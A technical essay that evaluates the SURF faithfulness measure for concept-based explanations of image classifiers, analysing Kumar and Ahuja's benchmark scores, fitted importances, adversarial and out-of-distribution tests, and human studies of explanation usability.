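| 1 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

With a factor of 0, the surrogate gives every class a probability of 1/101, so its output contains no information about the image. Its EMD is 0.89 − 0.01, or 0.88. A surrogate whose logits are a tenth of the right size has almost the same EMD, even though it ranks the classes perfectly.

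The penalty is also asymmetric. Doubling the logits can add at most 0.11 to the top class's probability, because the other classes hold only that much, while halving them removes 0.67. Logit error doesn't help much here, since averaging over all 101 logits dilutes the error in the only one that is wrong. Doubling the logits also gives the same logit error as setting them all to zero.

In Kumar and Ahuja's March 2026 test with perfect concept vectors and random importances, SURF's surrogate chose the same class as the model on 97.5% of images, but its EMD was 0.862. Logits that were much too small would produce this combination, although the scores alone don't prove that this was the cause. With random concept vectors as well, the EMD was 0.883, so explanations with perfect and random vectors were barely distinguishable by EMD. The October 2025 version of the test had lower agreement but a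 much better EMD of 0.380.

Penalising a wrong scale is appropriate if the user is meant to infer the model's confidence from the explanation, but EMD is the wrong measure for someone who only wants to know which class the model predicts. A simple check is to find the constant factor that gives the lowest EMD on the training images and report the test score with and without it. A large improvement would show that the main fault was scale.

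The score also depends on the model's confidence, which no explanation controls. When the model is unsure, small logit errors move a lot of probability. If two classes are tied at 0.5, an error of 0.4 in the gap between their logits moves about 0.1 of the probability. If one class has 0.98, the same error toward the other class moves only about 0.01. Kumar and Ahuja suggest a similar effect in VGG11, an older image network. A sparse autoencoder's explanation of it had a logit error of only 0.47 but an EMD of 0.567, and they believe VGG11's probabilities are more nuanced than those of their ResNet-50.

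An EMD of 0.5 can therefore mean different things for different models, even though the scale always runs from 0 to 1. Comparing several explanations of the same model on the same images is safer, because the model's confidence is the same for all of them. It would also help to report the EMD of an uninformative surrogate as a reference point, such as one that gives every class the same probability. $R^2$, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses to score surrogates, already has such a reference point. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect match, and a negative value means that the surrogate does worse than a constant prediction.

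### Outputs that are not class probabilities

EMD in this form needs two sets of probabilities that each sum to 1. A network that estimates a person's age returns a single number, so there is no probability to move between classes, and Kumar and Ahuja report only the mean absolute error. The case for a second measure is weaker there because the error is in years, which people can interpret directly.

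A network that marks the attributes of a face falls in between. A person can have both glasses and a beard, so the probabilities of different attributes don't sum to 1. Kumar and Ahuja report the logit error for this network and the accuracy of the surrogate's yes-or-no answers. They could also have treated each attribute as a separate choice between "yes" and "no". The EMD for one attribute would then be the absolute difference between the model's and the surrogate's probabilities of "yes", and averaging over the attributes would give a score between 0 and 1.

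## How existing methods score, and whether concepts or weights are at fault

Most of the concept methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested do badly on SURF. For the benchmark in the March 2026 version of their paper, they applied seven methods to a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 101 object classes of Caltech-101 and classifies 95.61% of its test images correctly. They allowed five concepts per output, so most methods had five concepts for each class.

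| Method | EMD | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

In the same version of the paper, random concepts with random importances received an EMD of 0.883. ConceptSHAP and CRAFT score almost the same, and CDISCO scores worse. A surrogate scores worse than an uninformative one only if it puts probability on the wrong classes, and CDISCO's surrogate agrees with the model less often than random guessing would (1%).

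CRAFT and ConceptSHAP have almost the same EMD but fail in different ways. CRAFT's surrogate picks the model's class nine times out of ten, so its explanations contain information about the prediction, though they don't produce the right probabilities. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rarely picks the model's class.

The four best methods are within one percentage point of each other on top-1 agreement, and all four would look nearly perfect if only agreement were reported. However, their EMDs differ by a factor of three. HU-MCD agrees with the model slightly more often than the autoencoder does, but its EMD is twice as high. Even for the autoencoder, about a fifth of the probability has to move on average to turn the explanation's output into the model's.

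### Other networks and tasks

Kumar and Ahuja repeated the object test on two image networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The autoencoder was the most faithful method on both, but the ranking of the other methods differed. On VGG11, ICE reproduced the top class accurately but had large logit errors. On InceptionV3, ICE was not faithful, and MCD ranked second.

The scores also differed between networks. On VGG11, every method, including the autoencoder, had an EMD above 0.5. The autoencoder led on three networks, but its EMD of 0.195 applies only to the ResNet-50.

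The benchmark includes two tasks without competing classes, marking attributes of celebrity faces and estimating age. The results for the face attributes include no EMD, so they don't fit on the scale of the table above. On average, the autoencoder's explanation differed from the age network's estimate by 3.67 years, while the network's estimate differed from people's real ages by 5.14 years.

An explanation's error is measured against the network's estimate and the network's error against real age, so a smaller error for the explanation doesn't show that it is good enough. If the network estimates that a 40-year-old woman is 46, a faithful explanation should also lead to 46, and one that leads to 40 is off by six years. Together, the two figures show only that the explanation's average error as an estimate of real age is between 1.47 and 8.81 years. A better comparison would be the error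 of a surrogate that gives every face the network's average estimate.

### Adding more concepts

The limit of five concepts per class is set for readability. At the last layer of a pooled network, one concept per class is enough for a perfect score if that concept is the class weight vector. Concepts that people might recognise usually account for less of the prediction, so the number allowed can affect which method scores best.

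The SURF ranking of MCD and HU-MCD depends on the number of concepts. HU-MCD scores better with five, but Kumar and Ahuja's plots show MCD overtaking it as more are added. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), which introduces HU-MCD, claims that the method makes concepts easier to understand while maintaining faithfulness. Its deletion test placed HU-MCD ahead of MCD, but SURF gives the same order only for short explanations.

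These results may be compatible. A method does well on a deletion test if it ranks the most damaging concepts first, whereas SURF adds up all the concepts and checks the total. HU-MCD could find better leading concepts while MCD covers more of the embedding once it has enough concepts. A developer who claims that one of these methods is more faithful therefore needs to state both the measure and the number of concepts.

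### How equal the comparison is

Five concepts can cover more of the embedding in MCD and HU-MCD than in ICE and CRAFT, because the first two methods represent each concept as a subspace and the other two use a single direction. If each subspace had ten dimensions, five concepts would cover up to 50 of the embedding's 2,048 dimensions, while ICE's would cover five. This larger capacity may explain some of the MCD family's advantage in the benchmark.

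The autoencoder has 505 concepts, the same total as five for each of 101 classes, but all classes share them and it selects five for each image. There are about 268 billion ways to choose five concepts from 505, so the explanation can adapt to what is in the picture, whereas ICE must use the same five concepts to explain the evidence for "car" in every image.

Sharing also increases the number of importances. A concept that belongs to one class has one importance, so 505 concepts have 505. A shared concept has one for every class, so 505 concepts have 505 × 101, or 51,005. Single explanations don't get longer, and sharing makes comparisons easier. Someone who asks why the network chose "car" over "bus" looks at the same five concepts for both classes, instead of five for each. But someone who wants to know what the network generally looks for in a car has to read a much longer list. The autoencoder's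 lead is therefore fair evidence about explanations of single images, but weaker evidence about explanations of whole classes.

The importances weren't comparable either, because MCD's were in the units that SURF's sum requires and ICE's TCAV scores were not. The gap between MCD's EMD of 0.426 and ICE's 0.628 could therefore come entirely from the importances, even if the concepts were equally good. A further test would be to calculate ICE's importances the same way as MCD's and score it again.

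The scores also depend on how each method was implemented. The code released by CDISCO's developers lacked the part that calculates gradients, so Kumar, Ahuja and Dalal wrote it themselves for the April 2025 version of their paper. For ConceptSHAP, they used a third-party version, in which they corrected the completeness score and calculated Shapley values with a faster method. CDISCO and ConceptSHAP had some of the worst scores. Those scores may well be deserved, but mistakes in the reimplementation could also have caused them. The researchers who designed the measure produced all the scores, but they have released their code, so the developers of the low-scoring methods could check whether their methods were run as intended.

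### Why MCD's score changed from 0.079 to 0.426

MCD's EMD was 0.079 in the October 2025 version of the benchmark and 0.426 in March 2026. The October score would have beaten every method in the March table. For the March test, Kumar and Ahuja set MCD's residual to zero and used a network trained with label smoothing, and either choice can change the score substantially.

MCD's concepts and residual together account for the whole logit, so a surrogate that treats the residual as another concept can reproduce the model no matter how poor the real concepts are. It is right to set the residual to zero when testing the explanation, because a user can't recognise anything in it.

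Label smoothing changes the network instead of the explanation. In ordinary training, the target for a picture of a car is a probability of 1 for "car" and 0 for every other class. The network can never reach that target, so training keeps widening the gap between the car logit and the others. Label smoothing takes some of the probability, commonly a tenth, and spreads it evenly over all the classes. With 101 classes, the target for "car" becomes about 0.90, which the network reaches when the car logit is 6.8 above each of the others.

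Suppose a surrogate's logits are all exactly half of what they should be, once for a smoothed network and once for a more confident one whose top logit is 15 points ahead.

| Model's lead in logits | Model's top probability | Surrogate's top probability | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The explanation has the same fault in both rows, but its EMD is about 13 times higher for the smoothed network. A change in training alone could therefore cause a rise as large as MCD's.

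The two scores don't show how much of the rise came from the residual and how much from the network. But the explanation that combined perfect concept vectors with random importances has no residual, and its EMD also rose, from 0.380 in October to 0.862 in March. So something other than the treatment of MCD's residual must have changed between the versions, perhaps the network's confidence or the way the random numbers were drawn.

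CRAFT shows a similar pattern over a longer period. In April 2025, on a ResNet-50 with its pooling step intact, its top-1 agreement was 86.1% and its EMD was 0.231. In March 2026, agreement was slightly better at 90.6%, but EMD rose to 0.878. The number of concepts also changed, so label smoothing may be only part of the reason.

The distance between MCD's explanations and the network's output, an EMD of 0.426, might therefore be different for a more confident ResNet-50. The choice of network can also affect comparisons within the March table, because using a smoothed network penalises methods with scale errors more than others.

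### Two possible culprits

In the March version, Kumar and Ahuja attribute bad scores partly to the importances, which most methods don't require to add up to the logit. In the April version, they argue that the concepts are at fault. Methods such as ICE and CRAFT find a class's concepts by looking for directions that describe the embeddings of that class's pictures well, and they ignore the weights that the last layer applies to those embeddings. But the weight vector for "dog" has to produce a low dog logit for pictures of flowers as well as a high one for pictures of dogs. Concepts derived only from pictures of dogs may explain the high logit without explaining the low one.

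*Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) looks for this mismatch in a ResNet-50. The model's last embeddings contain no negative numbers, because the preceding layer replaces negative values with zero. But at least 49% of the weights for every class are negative, so the class weight vectors don't point in the same directions as the embeddings. The weight vectors of different classes are also nearly perpendicular.

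These figures limit how closely a single non-negative concept can match a class weight vector. Suppose half of a class's weights are negative and the positive and negative weights are similar in size. The non-negative direction closest to the class weight vector keeps the positive weights and sets the others to zero. Its cosine similarity with that vector is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, so even the best such concept misses half of the vector's squared length.

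Several concepts together can avoid this limit if some of their importances are negative. For example, a "petals" concept with a negative importance could lower the dog logit for a flower. But TCAV shares and Sobol indices are never negative. When a method combines these importances with non-negative concepts and scores, every contribution to a logit is zero or positive, so the explanation cannot represent evidence against a class. The fault then lies in the combination, because either negative importances or concepts with negative components could fix the problem.

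### Fitting new importances to old concepts

An experiment in the April version comes close to separating the two causes. Kumar and colleagues kept each method's concepts and searched for the importance weights that minimise the logit error on the training images. If the error stays high, the concepts can't reproduce the network's output with any weights.

The network was the altered ResNet-50 without its pooling step, which was about 92.75% accurate. It has 49 positions, and each method found 49 concepts per class, nearly ten times as many as in the March benchmark. Training images were assigned to classes by the network's predictions, not the correct labels, and the results were scored on a test set with equal numbers of images from each class.

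The comparison includes plain clustering (K-means), non-negative factorisation and principal component analysis. These methods have no importance measure, so each of their concepts was given an importance of 1. The last column of the table comes from a second fit, which also learned where in the picture each concept is expected for each class. The bottom row shows results for concepts optimised for faithfulness.

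| Method | Logit error, original importances | Logit error, fitted | EMD, original importances | EMD, fitted | EMD, fitted with locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 106.8 | 0.979 | 0.120 | 0.534 | 0.203 |
| non-negative factorisation | 83.65 | 0.813 | 0.933 | 0.303 | 0.097 |
| principal component analysis | 15.31 | 0.719 | 0.879 | 0.216 | 0.055 |
| CDISCO | 3.307 | 1.529 | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.886 |
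| ICE | 359.0 | 0.814 | 0.977 | 0.308 | 0.121 |
| CRAFT | 4.260 | 0.780 | 0.799 | 0.420 | 0.203 |
| ConceptSHAP | 2.044 | 0.805 | 0.870 | 0.631 | 0.426 |
| optimised concepts | – | 0.498 | – | 0.123 | 0.023 |

New importances improved the EMD of every method except K-means. The surrogate's agreement with the model rose from 12% to 85% with principal component analysis, and from 1.7% to 80.1% with ICE. Kumar and colleagues conclude that existing methods may be finding faithful concepts but assigning them inadequate importances.

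ICE is the clearest example. It uses non-negative factorisation, so its concepts should be much like those of plain factorisation, and after fitting, the two have almost identical EMDs of 0.308 and 0.303. Before fitting, ICE with its own TCAV scores had a logit error of 359.0, much worse than the 83.65 for plain factorisation with every importance set to 1.

The same thing happened in the unaltered ResNet-50, which needs only one concept per class. Plain factorisation with importances of 1 agreed with the model on 97.9% of images and had an EMD of 0.171. ICE agreed on 27.6% and had an EMD of 0.733. Once both had fitted importances, their EMDs were 0.837 and 0.836. ICE's concepts therefore seem unlikely to have caused the original difference, though something in the code, such as how it scales the concept vectors, might have contributed along with the TCAV scores.

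The experiment slightly overstates how much the importances are at fault, because the fit also learns a new bias for every class, and some of the improvement in the "fitted" columns may come from those biases. The fit can also correct an error of scale, which a method's developers could fix with one multiplication. Reporting a version that learned only a single factor for all classes and concepts would have helped, since it would show how many of the original importances were wrong relative to one another.

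### When better-fitting importances make an explanation worse

K-means is the exception in the table. Its logit error fell by a factor of more than 100, but its EMD rose from 0.120 to 0.534 and its agreement fell from 90% to 58%. The effect was even stronger in the unaltered ResNet-50, where the logit error fell from 2.861 to 0.671 while the EMD rose from 0.170 to 0.838 and agreement fell from 98.0% to 5.6%. Plain factorisation, principal component analysis and CRAFT worsened in much the same way on that network.

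Kumar and colleagues explain that these concepts can't reproduce both the predicted class and the others, so the fit favours the others. This happens because each class is the right answer for only about one image in 101, so getting that image wrong adds little to the average absolute error that the fit minimises.

Take a network whose car logit is 10 for the one picture of a car and 0 for the other 100 pictures. The only concept for "car" scores 3 on the car, 2 on 50 of the other pictures and 1 on the remaining 50. Here are two candidates for its importance:

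| Importance | Bias | Logit for the car | Logits for the others | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 10 | 5 or 0 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

With an importance of 5, the surrogate gives the car its correct logit and keeps it well ahead of everything else. Minimising logit error gives an importance of 0, which has a much smaller average error because it is correct on 100 of the 101 pictures, but the surrogate can then never recognise a car.

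The EMD of 0.838 after fitting doesn't measure how good K-means concepts can be, because they had already reached 0.170 with their original importances of 1. The fit could have chosen those same importances, so if it had minimized EMD, it would have done at least as well as they did on the training images.

A low EMD after fitting shows that the concepts work with some set of weights, but a high EMD doesn't prove that the concepts are at fault. The concepts from principal component analysis and ICE do well by this standard, while ConceptSHAP's EMD of 0.631 doesn't settle whether its concepts or its weights are the problem. Fitting the weights to the probabilities instead, or to both measures at once, would be a fairer test.

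CDISCO's concepts lack something that the network uses, unless an implementation error produced the wrong concepts. Its logit error was still 1.529 after the importances were fitted to minimise that error, about twice that of any other method except K-means. Fitting the importances is a convex problem, so the search could not have got stuck in a local minimum worse than the best solution. CDISCO's EMD also barely moved, from 0.985 to 0.968, though that alone would be weak evidence.

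### How much of the error better concepts could remove

Kumar and colleagues also fitted the concepts, and they call the results optimally faithful concepts. In the altered ResNet-50, these reached a logit error of 0.498 without locations. This figure estimates the lowest error that any concepts could reach under the same conditions.

This is because, without locations, the surrogate treats all 49 positions alike. However many concepts a class has, their importance-weighted sum is a single vector, which the surrogate applies to the average embedding. Fitting the concepts means finding the best such vector for each class, which is again a convex problem. The remaining error of 0.498 comes mostly from ignoring locations, so no choice of concepts or importances could remove much of it.

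The error above this floor has two parts: one that new importances remove and one that only new concepts remove. CRAFT's original logit error was 4.260. New importances cut it to 0.780, and new concepts could cut it to 0.498. Importances therefore account for 3.480 of the 3.762 avoidable points, or 93%. The same calculation, which is not in Kumar and colleagues' paper, gives the following shares.

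| Method | Avoidable logit error | Share removed by new importances |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 358.5 | 99.9% |
| principal component analysis | 14.8 | 98.5% |
| CRAFT | 3.8 | 93% |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.5 | 80% |
| CDISCO | 2.8 | 63% |

These shares count the importances and biases together, and they can make the concepts look better than they are. When a method's original logits were far too large, as ICE's were, most of the improvement comes from correcting their scale, but the small error that remains can still change the softmax probabilities a lot. CRAFT's fitted surrogate is only 0.282 points above the floor in logit error, but its EMD is 0.420, compared with 0.123 for the optimised concepts. Bad importances seem to be the larger fault in most of these methods, but even with the importances replaced, their concepts score worse than the best available ones.

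### What the locations add

Learning where concepts should appear for each class lowered every method's EMD in the altered network. With principal component analysis, EMD fell from 0.216 to 0.055, and agreement reached 98.9%. Even with K-means concepts, it fell to 0.203. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that an explanation has to include locations to be faithful.

Some of the improvement comes from giving the fit more freedom. Each class has 49 importances without locations, but 49 × 49, or 2,401, weights with them. The larger fit could still weight all positions equally, so it can't do worse on the training images. But the lower errors on new test images show that the locations capture something real about this network. This remedy isn't available for an ordinary ResNet-50, which has no locations to learn at its last layer.

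The result also concerns explanations that few people could use, since each class has 49 concepts and most participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study accepted at most 32. The explanations in the March benchmark are closer to what a user might read, but the benchmark lacks a similar experiment for MCD, HU-MCD and the sparse autoencoder, the three methods with the best scores. So there is no direct evidence on whether concepts or importances limit the faithfulness of these methods.

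### Concepts optimised for faithfulness

When locations were included, the optimised concepts reached an EMD of 0.023 in the altered ResNet-50, less than half the EMD of principal component analysis. They reached 0.005 in the unaltered ResNet-50 and reproduced a vision transformer perfectly.

In the last two networks, we know in advance that the best concept for each class is the class weight vector. A successful search therefore returns the perfectly faithful but almost useless "car direction" as the explanation of "car". The score of 0.005 confirms that the search works, but it doesn't measure whether people could understand concepts with such a low error. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the higher faithfulness makes the concepts less interpretable.

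The optimised concepts are also not always optimal. Fitting the concepts together with the importances and locations makes the problem non-convex, so the search can stop at a poor solution. On the altered EfficientNet, the optimised concepts had a logit error of 0.625, while K-means concepts with fitted importances and locations had 0.482. The optimised concepts still had the better EMD, at 0.090 against 0.132. Since the search could in principle have reached the K-means concepts, it must have missed a better solution.

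The vision transformer also shows that the same type of concept can suit one network and not another. K-means had a logit error of 0.766 and an EMD of 0.143 on the transformer, with all importances set to 1 and no fitting. With one cluster per class, each concept is the average embedding of its class, so the transformer's class weight vectors must lie fairly close to those averages. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the transformer's last layer may be doing something similar to clustering. In the unaltered ResNet-50, the same kind of concept had a similar EMD of 0.170 but a logit error of 2.861, so the concepts gave the right class without giving the right logits for the other classes.

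For someone choosing a method, this suggests fixing the importances first. This is easy at the last layer, where they can be calculated from the class weights or fitted to the model's outputs without changing the concepts that people have already learned to recognise. The benefit of changing the concepts is less certain, because nobody has yet shown that the only concepts with near-perfect scores in these experiments are readable.

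## What agreement between outputs can and cannot show

A SURF score is an average over test images, while the definition of faithfulness covers every possible image. A low score therefore doesn't show how well an explanation would match the network on other images. It also doesn't show whether people can use the explanation, or whether the network works in the way the explanation suggests.

### Images unlike the test set

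In the invented network, the concepts wheel and window leave out the third number of the embedding. For the photograph of the car, that number is 1 and the EMD is 0.108. Suppose another picture has the embedding (3, 2, 9). The network's logits for car, bus and bicycle are then 9.5, 4.5 and 5.5, but the explanation still gives 5, 4.5 and 1, so the EMD rises to 0.37. If the third number is small in every test picture, the average EMD won't show that the explanation can be this far off.

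For methods that score a concept with a dot product, we can write the error down. If the surrogate and the model use the same bias, the error in the logit of class $i$ is

$$\hat y_i - y_i = \Big(\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\mathbf{v}_{i,k} - \mathbf{w}_i\Big)\cdot \mathbf{h}$$

The vector in brackets is the same for every image, and for "car" it is (0, 0, −0.5). A low logit error on the test set can mean that this vector is short or that the test embeddings have small components along it. The outputs will also match on very different images only if the vector is short. Anyone with the network's weights can calculate its length without using any images, so reporting it alongside a SURF score would take little computation. The formula doesn't cover ICE and CRAFT, because their concept scores are not a linear function of the embedding.

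In the April 2025 version of their paper, Kumar and Ahuja tested the methods directly on unfamiliar images. They took the ResNet-50 without its pooling step, trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, and gave it pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of clothes. They kept the concepts they had found on the Caltech photographs but refitted the importances and locations for each method.

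| Concepts | EMD, Caltech-101 | EMD, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| non-negative factorisation | 0.097 | 0.254 |
| optimised for faithfulness | 0.023 | 0.070 |

Factorisation had the best Fashion-MNIST score of the earlier methods. That ranking is slightly uncertain because the published row for principal component analysis, which was the best earlier method on Caltech-101, has the same figures in two columns, possibly through a copying error.

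Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the optimised concepts remain faithful on a wide range of difficult inputs. The optimised concepts still have a much lower error than factorisation on these inputs, but their error was much lower to begin with, and both errors grew by a similar factor, 2.6 for factorisation and 3.0 for the optimised concepts. So the optimised concepts don't seem to be especially resistant to unfamiliar images. Two further collections, one of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets and one of textures, gave similar results, with EMDs above 0.14 for the earlier methods even after refitting.

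It is fair to test an explanation on a shirt even if the network has no class for shirts, because the network still outputs a prediction and an explanation is supposed to account for the network's mistakes. However, the network may be less confident about clothes than about the objects it was trained to classify, and the same logit errors would then move more probability.

Some methods find a class's concepts using only pictures of that class, so even the ordinary test set contains many images unlike the ones used to find those concepts. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Kumar and Ahuja give this as one reason for the poor scores in their benchmark.

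### Images chosen to separate the explanation from the model

An attacker can search for an image on which an explanation fails. The April 2025 version includes such an attack on 100 randomly chosen training images, with full access to both the network and the explanation. Each step changes the pixels to increase the EMD between the surrogate and the model, then limits the change so that it is only slightly visible. After 100 steps, the attack keeps whichever version of the image had the highest EMD.

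| Concepts | EMD before the attack | EMD after |
|---|---|---|
| principal component analysis | 0.038 | 0.627 |
| optimised for faithfulness | 0.009 | 0.388 |

An explanation that was almost perfect on the original photographs was off by more than a third of the probability on pictures that look nearly the same to a person. The attack may not find the worst picture within the limit, so the true worst-case error could be higher.

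This result doesn't mean the explanations are bad. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that an input on which an explanation fails can always be found, and few of the images a network processes come from someone who has studied its explanations. But a low SURF score doesn't protect against people who choose their own images and could gain from a misleading explanation, such as someone submitting photographs for an insurance claim.

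The October 2025 version uses a different attack that aims only to change the network's prediction and ignores the explanation. This raised the EMD significantly only for CDISCO and CRAFT. With the other methods, the explanation's output stayed roughly as close to the network's as before, even though the network was now wrong. A faithful explanation should behave this way. However, an unchanged EMD is a good result only if it was low before the attack, since a poor explanation's EMD can also stay high.

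The two attacks together suggest that ordinary adversarial images are a smaller problem for explanations than images made to target the explanation. The comparison is loose because the two versions of the paper used different networks and test conditions.

### The perfect explanation that explains nothing

Even a perfect score on every possible image wouldn't show that an explanation is useful. The model's class weight vectors get a perfect score when used as concepts, because the most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself, as Kumar and Ahuja observe.

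The only obvious name for the car vector is "car", so the user learns that the network answered "car" because the picture scored highly for car. No other explanation can score better than this one on EMD, logit error or top-1 agreement.

This also complicates comparisons between imperfect explanations. Suppose an explanation of "car" in the invented network may use only one concept. With the wheel direction (1, 0, 0) and an importance of 1, the car logit is 3 instead of 5.5. If we gradually tilt the vector towards (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) and raise its importance to 1.5, the logit reaches 5.5, but the vector is no longer specific to wheels. A developer who adjusted concepts to improve the score could lose the wheel concept this way without noticing. When one method has a lower EMD than another, its concepts may be closer to what the network uses, or they may be further from concepts that people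 recognise.

Kumar and Ahuja accept this limit. They say their benchmark evaluates only faithfulness, not interpretability, and they recommend reporting SURF together with an analysis of how understandable the concepts are. A small distance is a reason to study an explanation further, starting with what people can do with it.

### What people can do with an explanation

One test of understanding is whether a person who has seen the explanation can predict the model's outputs. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022), which evaluates explanations with human participants, states this standard in its title.

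The study by Ramaswamy and colleagues applies a similar test to explanations that add up concepts, the form SURF assumes. Each participant looked at ten photographs of scenes and ticked the concepts they could see from a list of 8, 16 or 32. As they ticked, the interface calculated a score for each of four scene classes. Participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

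The results are especially relevant to SURF because Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs on which the explanation, given the correct concept labels, ranked the network's own prediction first. The explanation's top-1 agreement among the four classes was therefore 100% by design.

| What participants saw | Match with the network's prediction | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
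| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| example images | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, the percentages show how often the network had predicted the class that scored highest from the participants' ticks. Guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, so the explanations did convey information. But accuracy was about 35 percentage points lower than a perfect explanation would allow. The interface did the arithmetic, so the loss came from participants failing to recognise concepts in the pictures. The explanations were also only 4.8 points better than ten example images, which took less time. That gap is small compared with the variation between participants, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 to 30 points.

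The study left out the images on which the explanation didn't match the network. Extra concepts would normally help by making the explanation match on more images, so the flat results for 8, 16 and 32 concepts don't prove that extra concepts are useless.

In another part of the study, participants saw how often explanations of different lengths were correct and chose the one they preferred. The most popular length was 16 concepts, chosen by 33%, followed by 8 concepts (28%) and 32 concepts (21%). Only 6% chose 64. Some participants put correctness above everything else, while others thought the last few points of accuracy weren't worth the extra length. So people seem willing to give up some faithfulness for a shorter explanation. But the participants knew little about machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that developers looking for faults in a model might choose differently.

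The study used named concepts that people had to detect by eye, so its results don't apply directly to the methods in the SURF benchmark. CRAFT or a sparse autoencoder calculates the concept scores itself, which would remove people's errors in ticking concepts, but the user then has to work out what each unnamed concept stands for. The study also doesn't report a distance between probabilities, so it doesn't show whether people would notice an improvement in EMD from, say, 0.4 to 0.2.

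### Different concepts with identical outputs

Even if an explanation is readable and its outputs match the network's on every image, another readable explanation could match equally well and give different reasons. Here are two explanations of the car photograph in the invented network. Each number is a concept's contribution to a logit, and "remainder" is a concept for the third number of the embedding.

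| | Car | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Explanation A** | | | |
| wheel | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| window | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| remainder | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Explanation B** | | | |
| wheel and window together | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| more wheel than window | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| remainder | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Total for either one** | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Explanation B replaces the separate wheel and window directions with the concept vectors (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0). Both explanations give the same totals for every photograph, so both have an EMD and a logit error of zero. But a user of A would learn that a window counts against "bicycle", while a user of B would learn that having more wheel than window counts in favour of it.

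This isn't a special feature of the example. Put the concept vectors of a perfect explanation into the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{V}$ and its importances into a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, so that the logits without biases are $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}$. For any invertible matrix $\mathbf{M}$,

$$(\mathbf{A}\mathbf{M}^{-1})(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{V})\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{V}\mathbf{h}$$

so the concepts $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{V}$ with the importances $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{M}^{-1}$ give the same output on every image. There are infinitely many such matrices. Rules such as non-negative scores or few active concepts narrow the choice, but those rules come from the designer of the method and not from the network's output.

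A and B both describe the last layer correctly. To prefer one, we would need evidence from elsewhere, for instance that an earlier part of the network detects wheels and windows separately.

### What happened before the last layer

SURF takes the final embedding as given. Two networks with identical last layers could both give the car photograph the embedding (3, 2, 1), with the 3 coming from the round shape of the wheels in one network and from the road beneath them in the other. If the test photographs always showed wheels on a road, the same explanation would get the same score for both networks. The score would not reveal this difference, which is most of what a user would want to know about the network.

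Matching outputs can hide a similar difference even within the last layer. In Kumar and Ahuja's April 2025 test on a photograph of a face, the explanations from CRAFT, principal component analysis and the optimised concepts all came close to the network's probability for "face", even without information about locations. But their contributions were spread over the whole face, while the network's came mostly from the mouth, chin and neck. This is only one photograph, but it shows that an explanation can nearly match the network's output while attributing it to the wrong parts of the image.

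Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a broader doubt about whether networks build their answers from the concepts in their explanations. They argue that if a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, then toilets should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. They examined explanations of ten kinds of scene from IBD, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from labelled concepts plus a residual. They used normalised average precision to measure how easy each scene and concept was to recognise, as they did with the bird features. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five most important concepts in its explanation all scored lower: 39.9% for toilet, 18.8% for shower, 12.6% for countertop, 11.1% for bathtub and 9.6% for screen door. For each of the ten scenes, at least one of the top five concepts scored lower than the scene itself.

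They hold that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict, because a network could combine several unreliable signs into a reliable answer. For example, when a bathroom's toilet is hidden, its shower may still be visible. The result is better seen as a warning that the explanation may be listing things that tend to occur in bathrooms. IBD's contributions can add up to the right prediction in either case.

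### Names that the distance never tests

SURF's formula doesn't use the names of the concepts. If an interface swapped the labels "wheel" and "window" by mistake, the vectors, scores, importances and EMD of 0.108 would stay the same, but the user would believe that wheels lower the model's score for bicycles.

Wrong or unstable names are a practical problem. NetDissect is a method that names neurons after the labelled concepts that activate them strongly. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it on the same network with two different sets of labelled images, known as probe datasets, and compared the names of 123 neurons. For 60 of them the names were very different. One neuron was named as a detector of pool tables with the first dataset and of horses with the second. Neurons that respond to more than one concept don't seem to explain most of these differences, because the score for the other dataset's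 concept was usually below the threshold that NetDissect uses for a strong response.

Only the pictures used to name the neuron had changed, while the neuron and its contribution to the output stayed the same. The unsupervised methods that SURF evaluates have a similar risk, because people name the concepts these methods find by looking at example images, and the name may depend on which examples they see.

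Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, while noting that few datasets with labelled concepts exist.

### The case for causal tests, and the reply

These gaps are the best argument for intervening on the network, as deletion tests do. Intervening can, for example, separate reliance on wheels from reliance on the road. It is also the obvious way to test an explanation used to predict how the network would behave when something changes.

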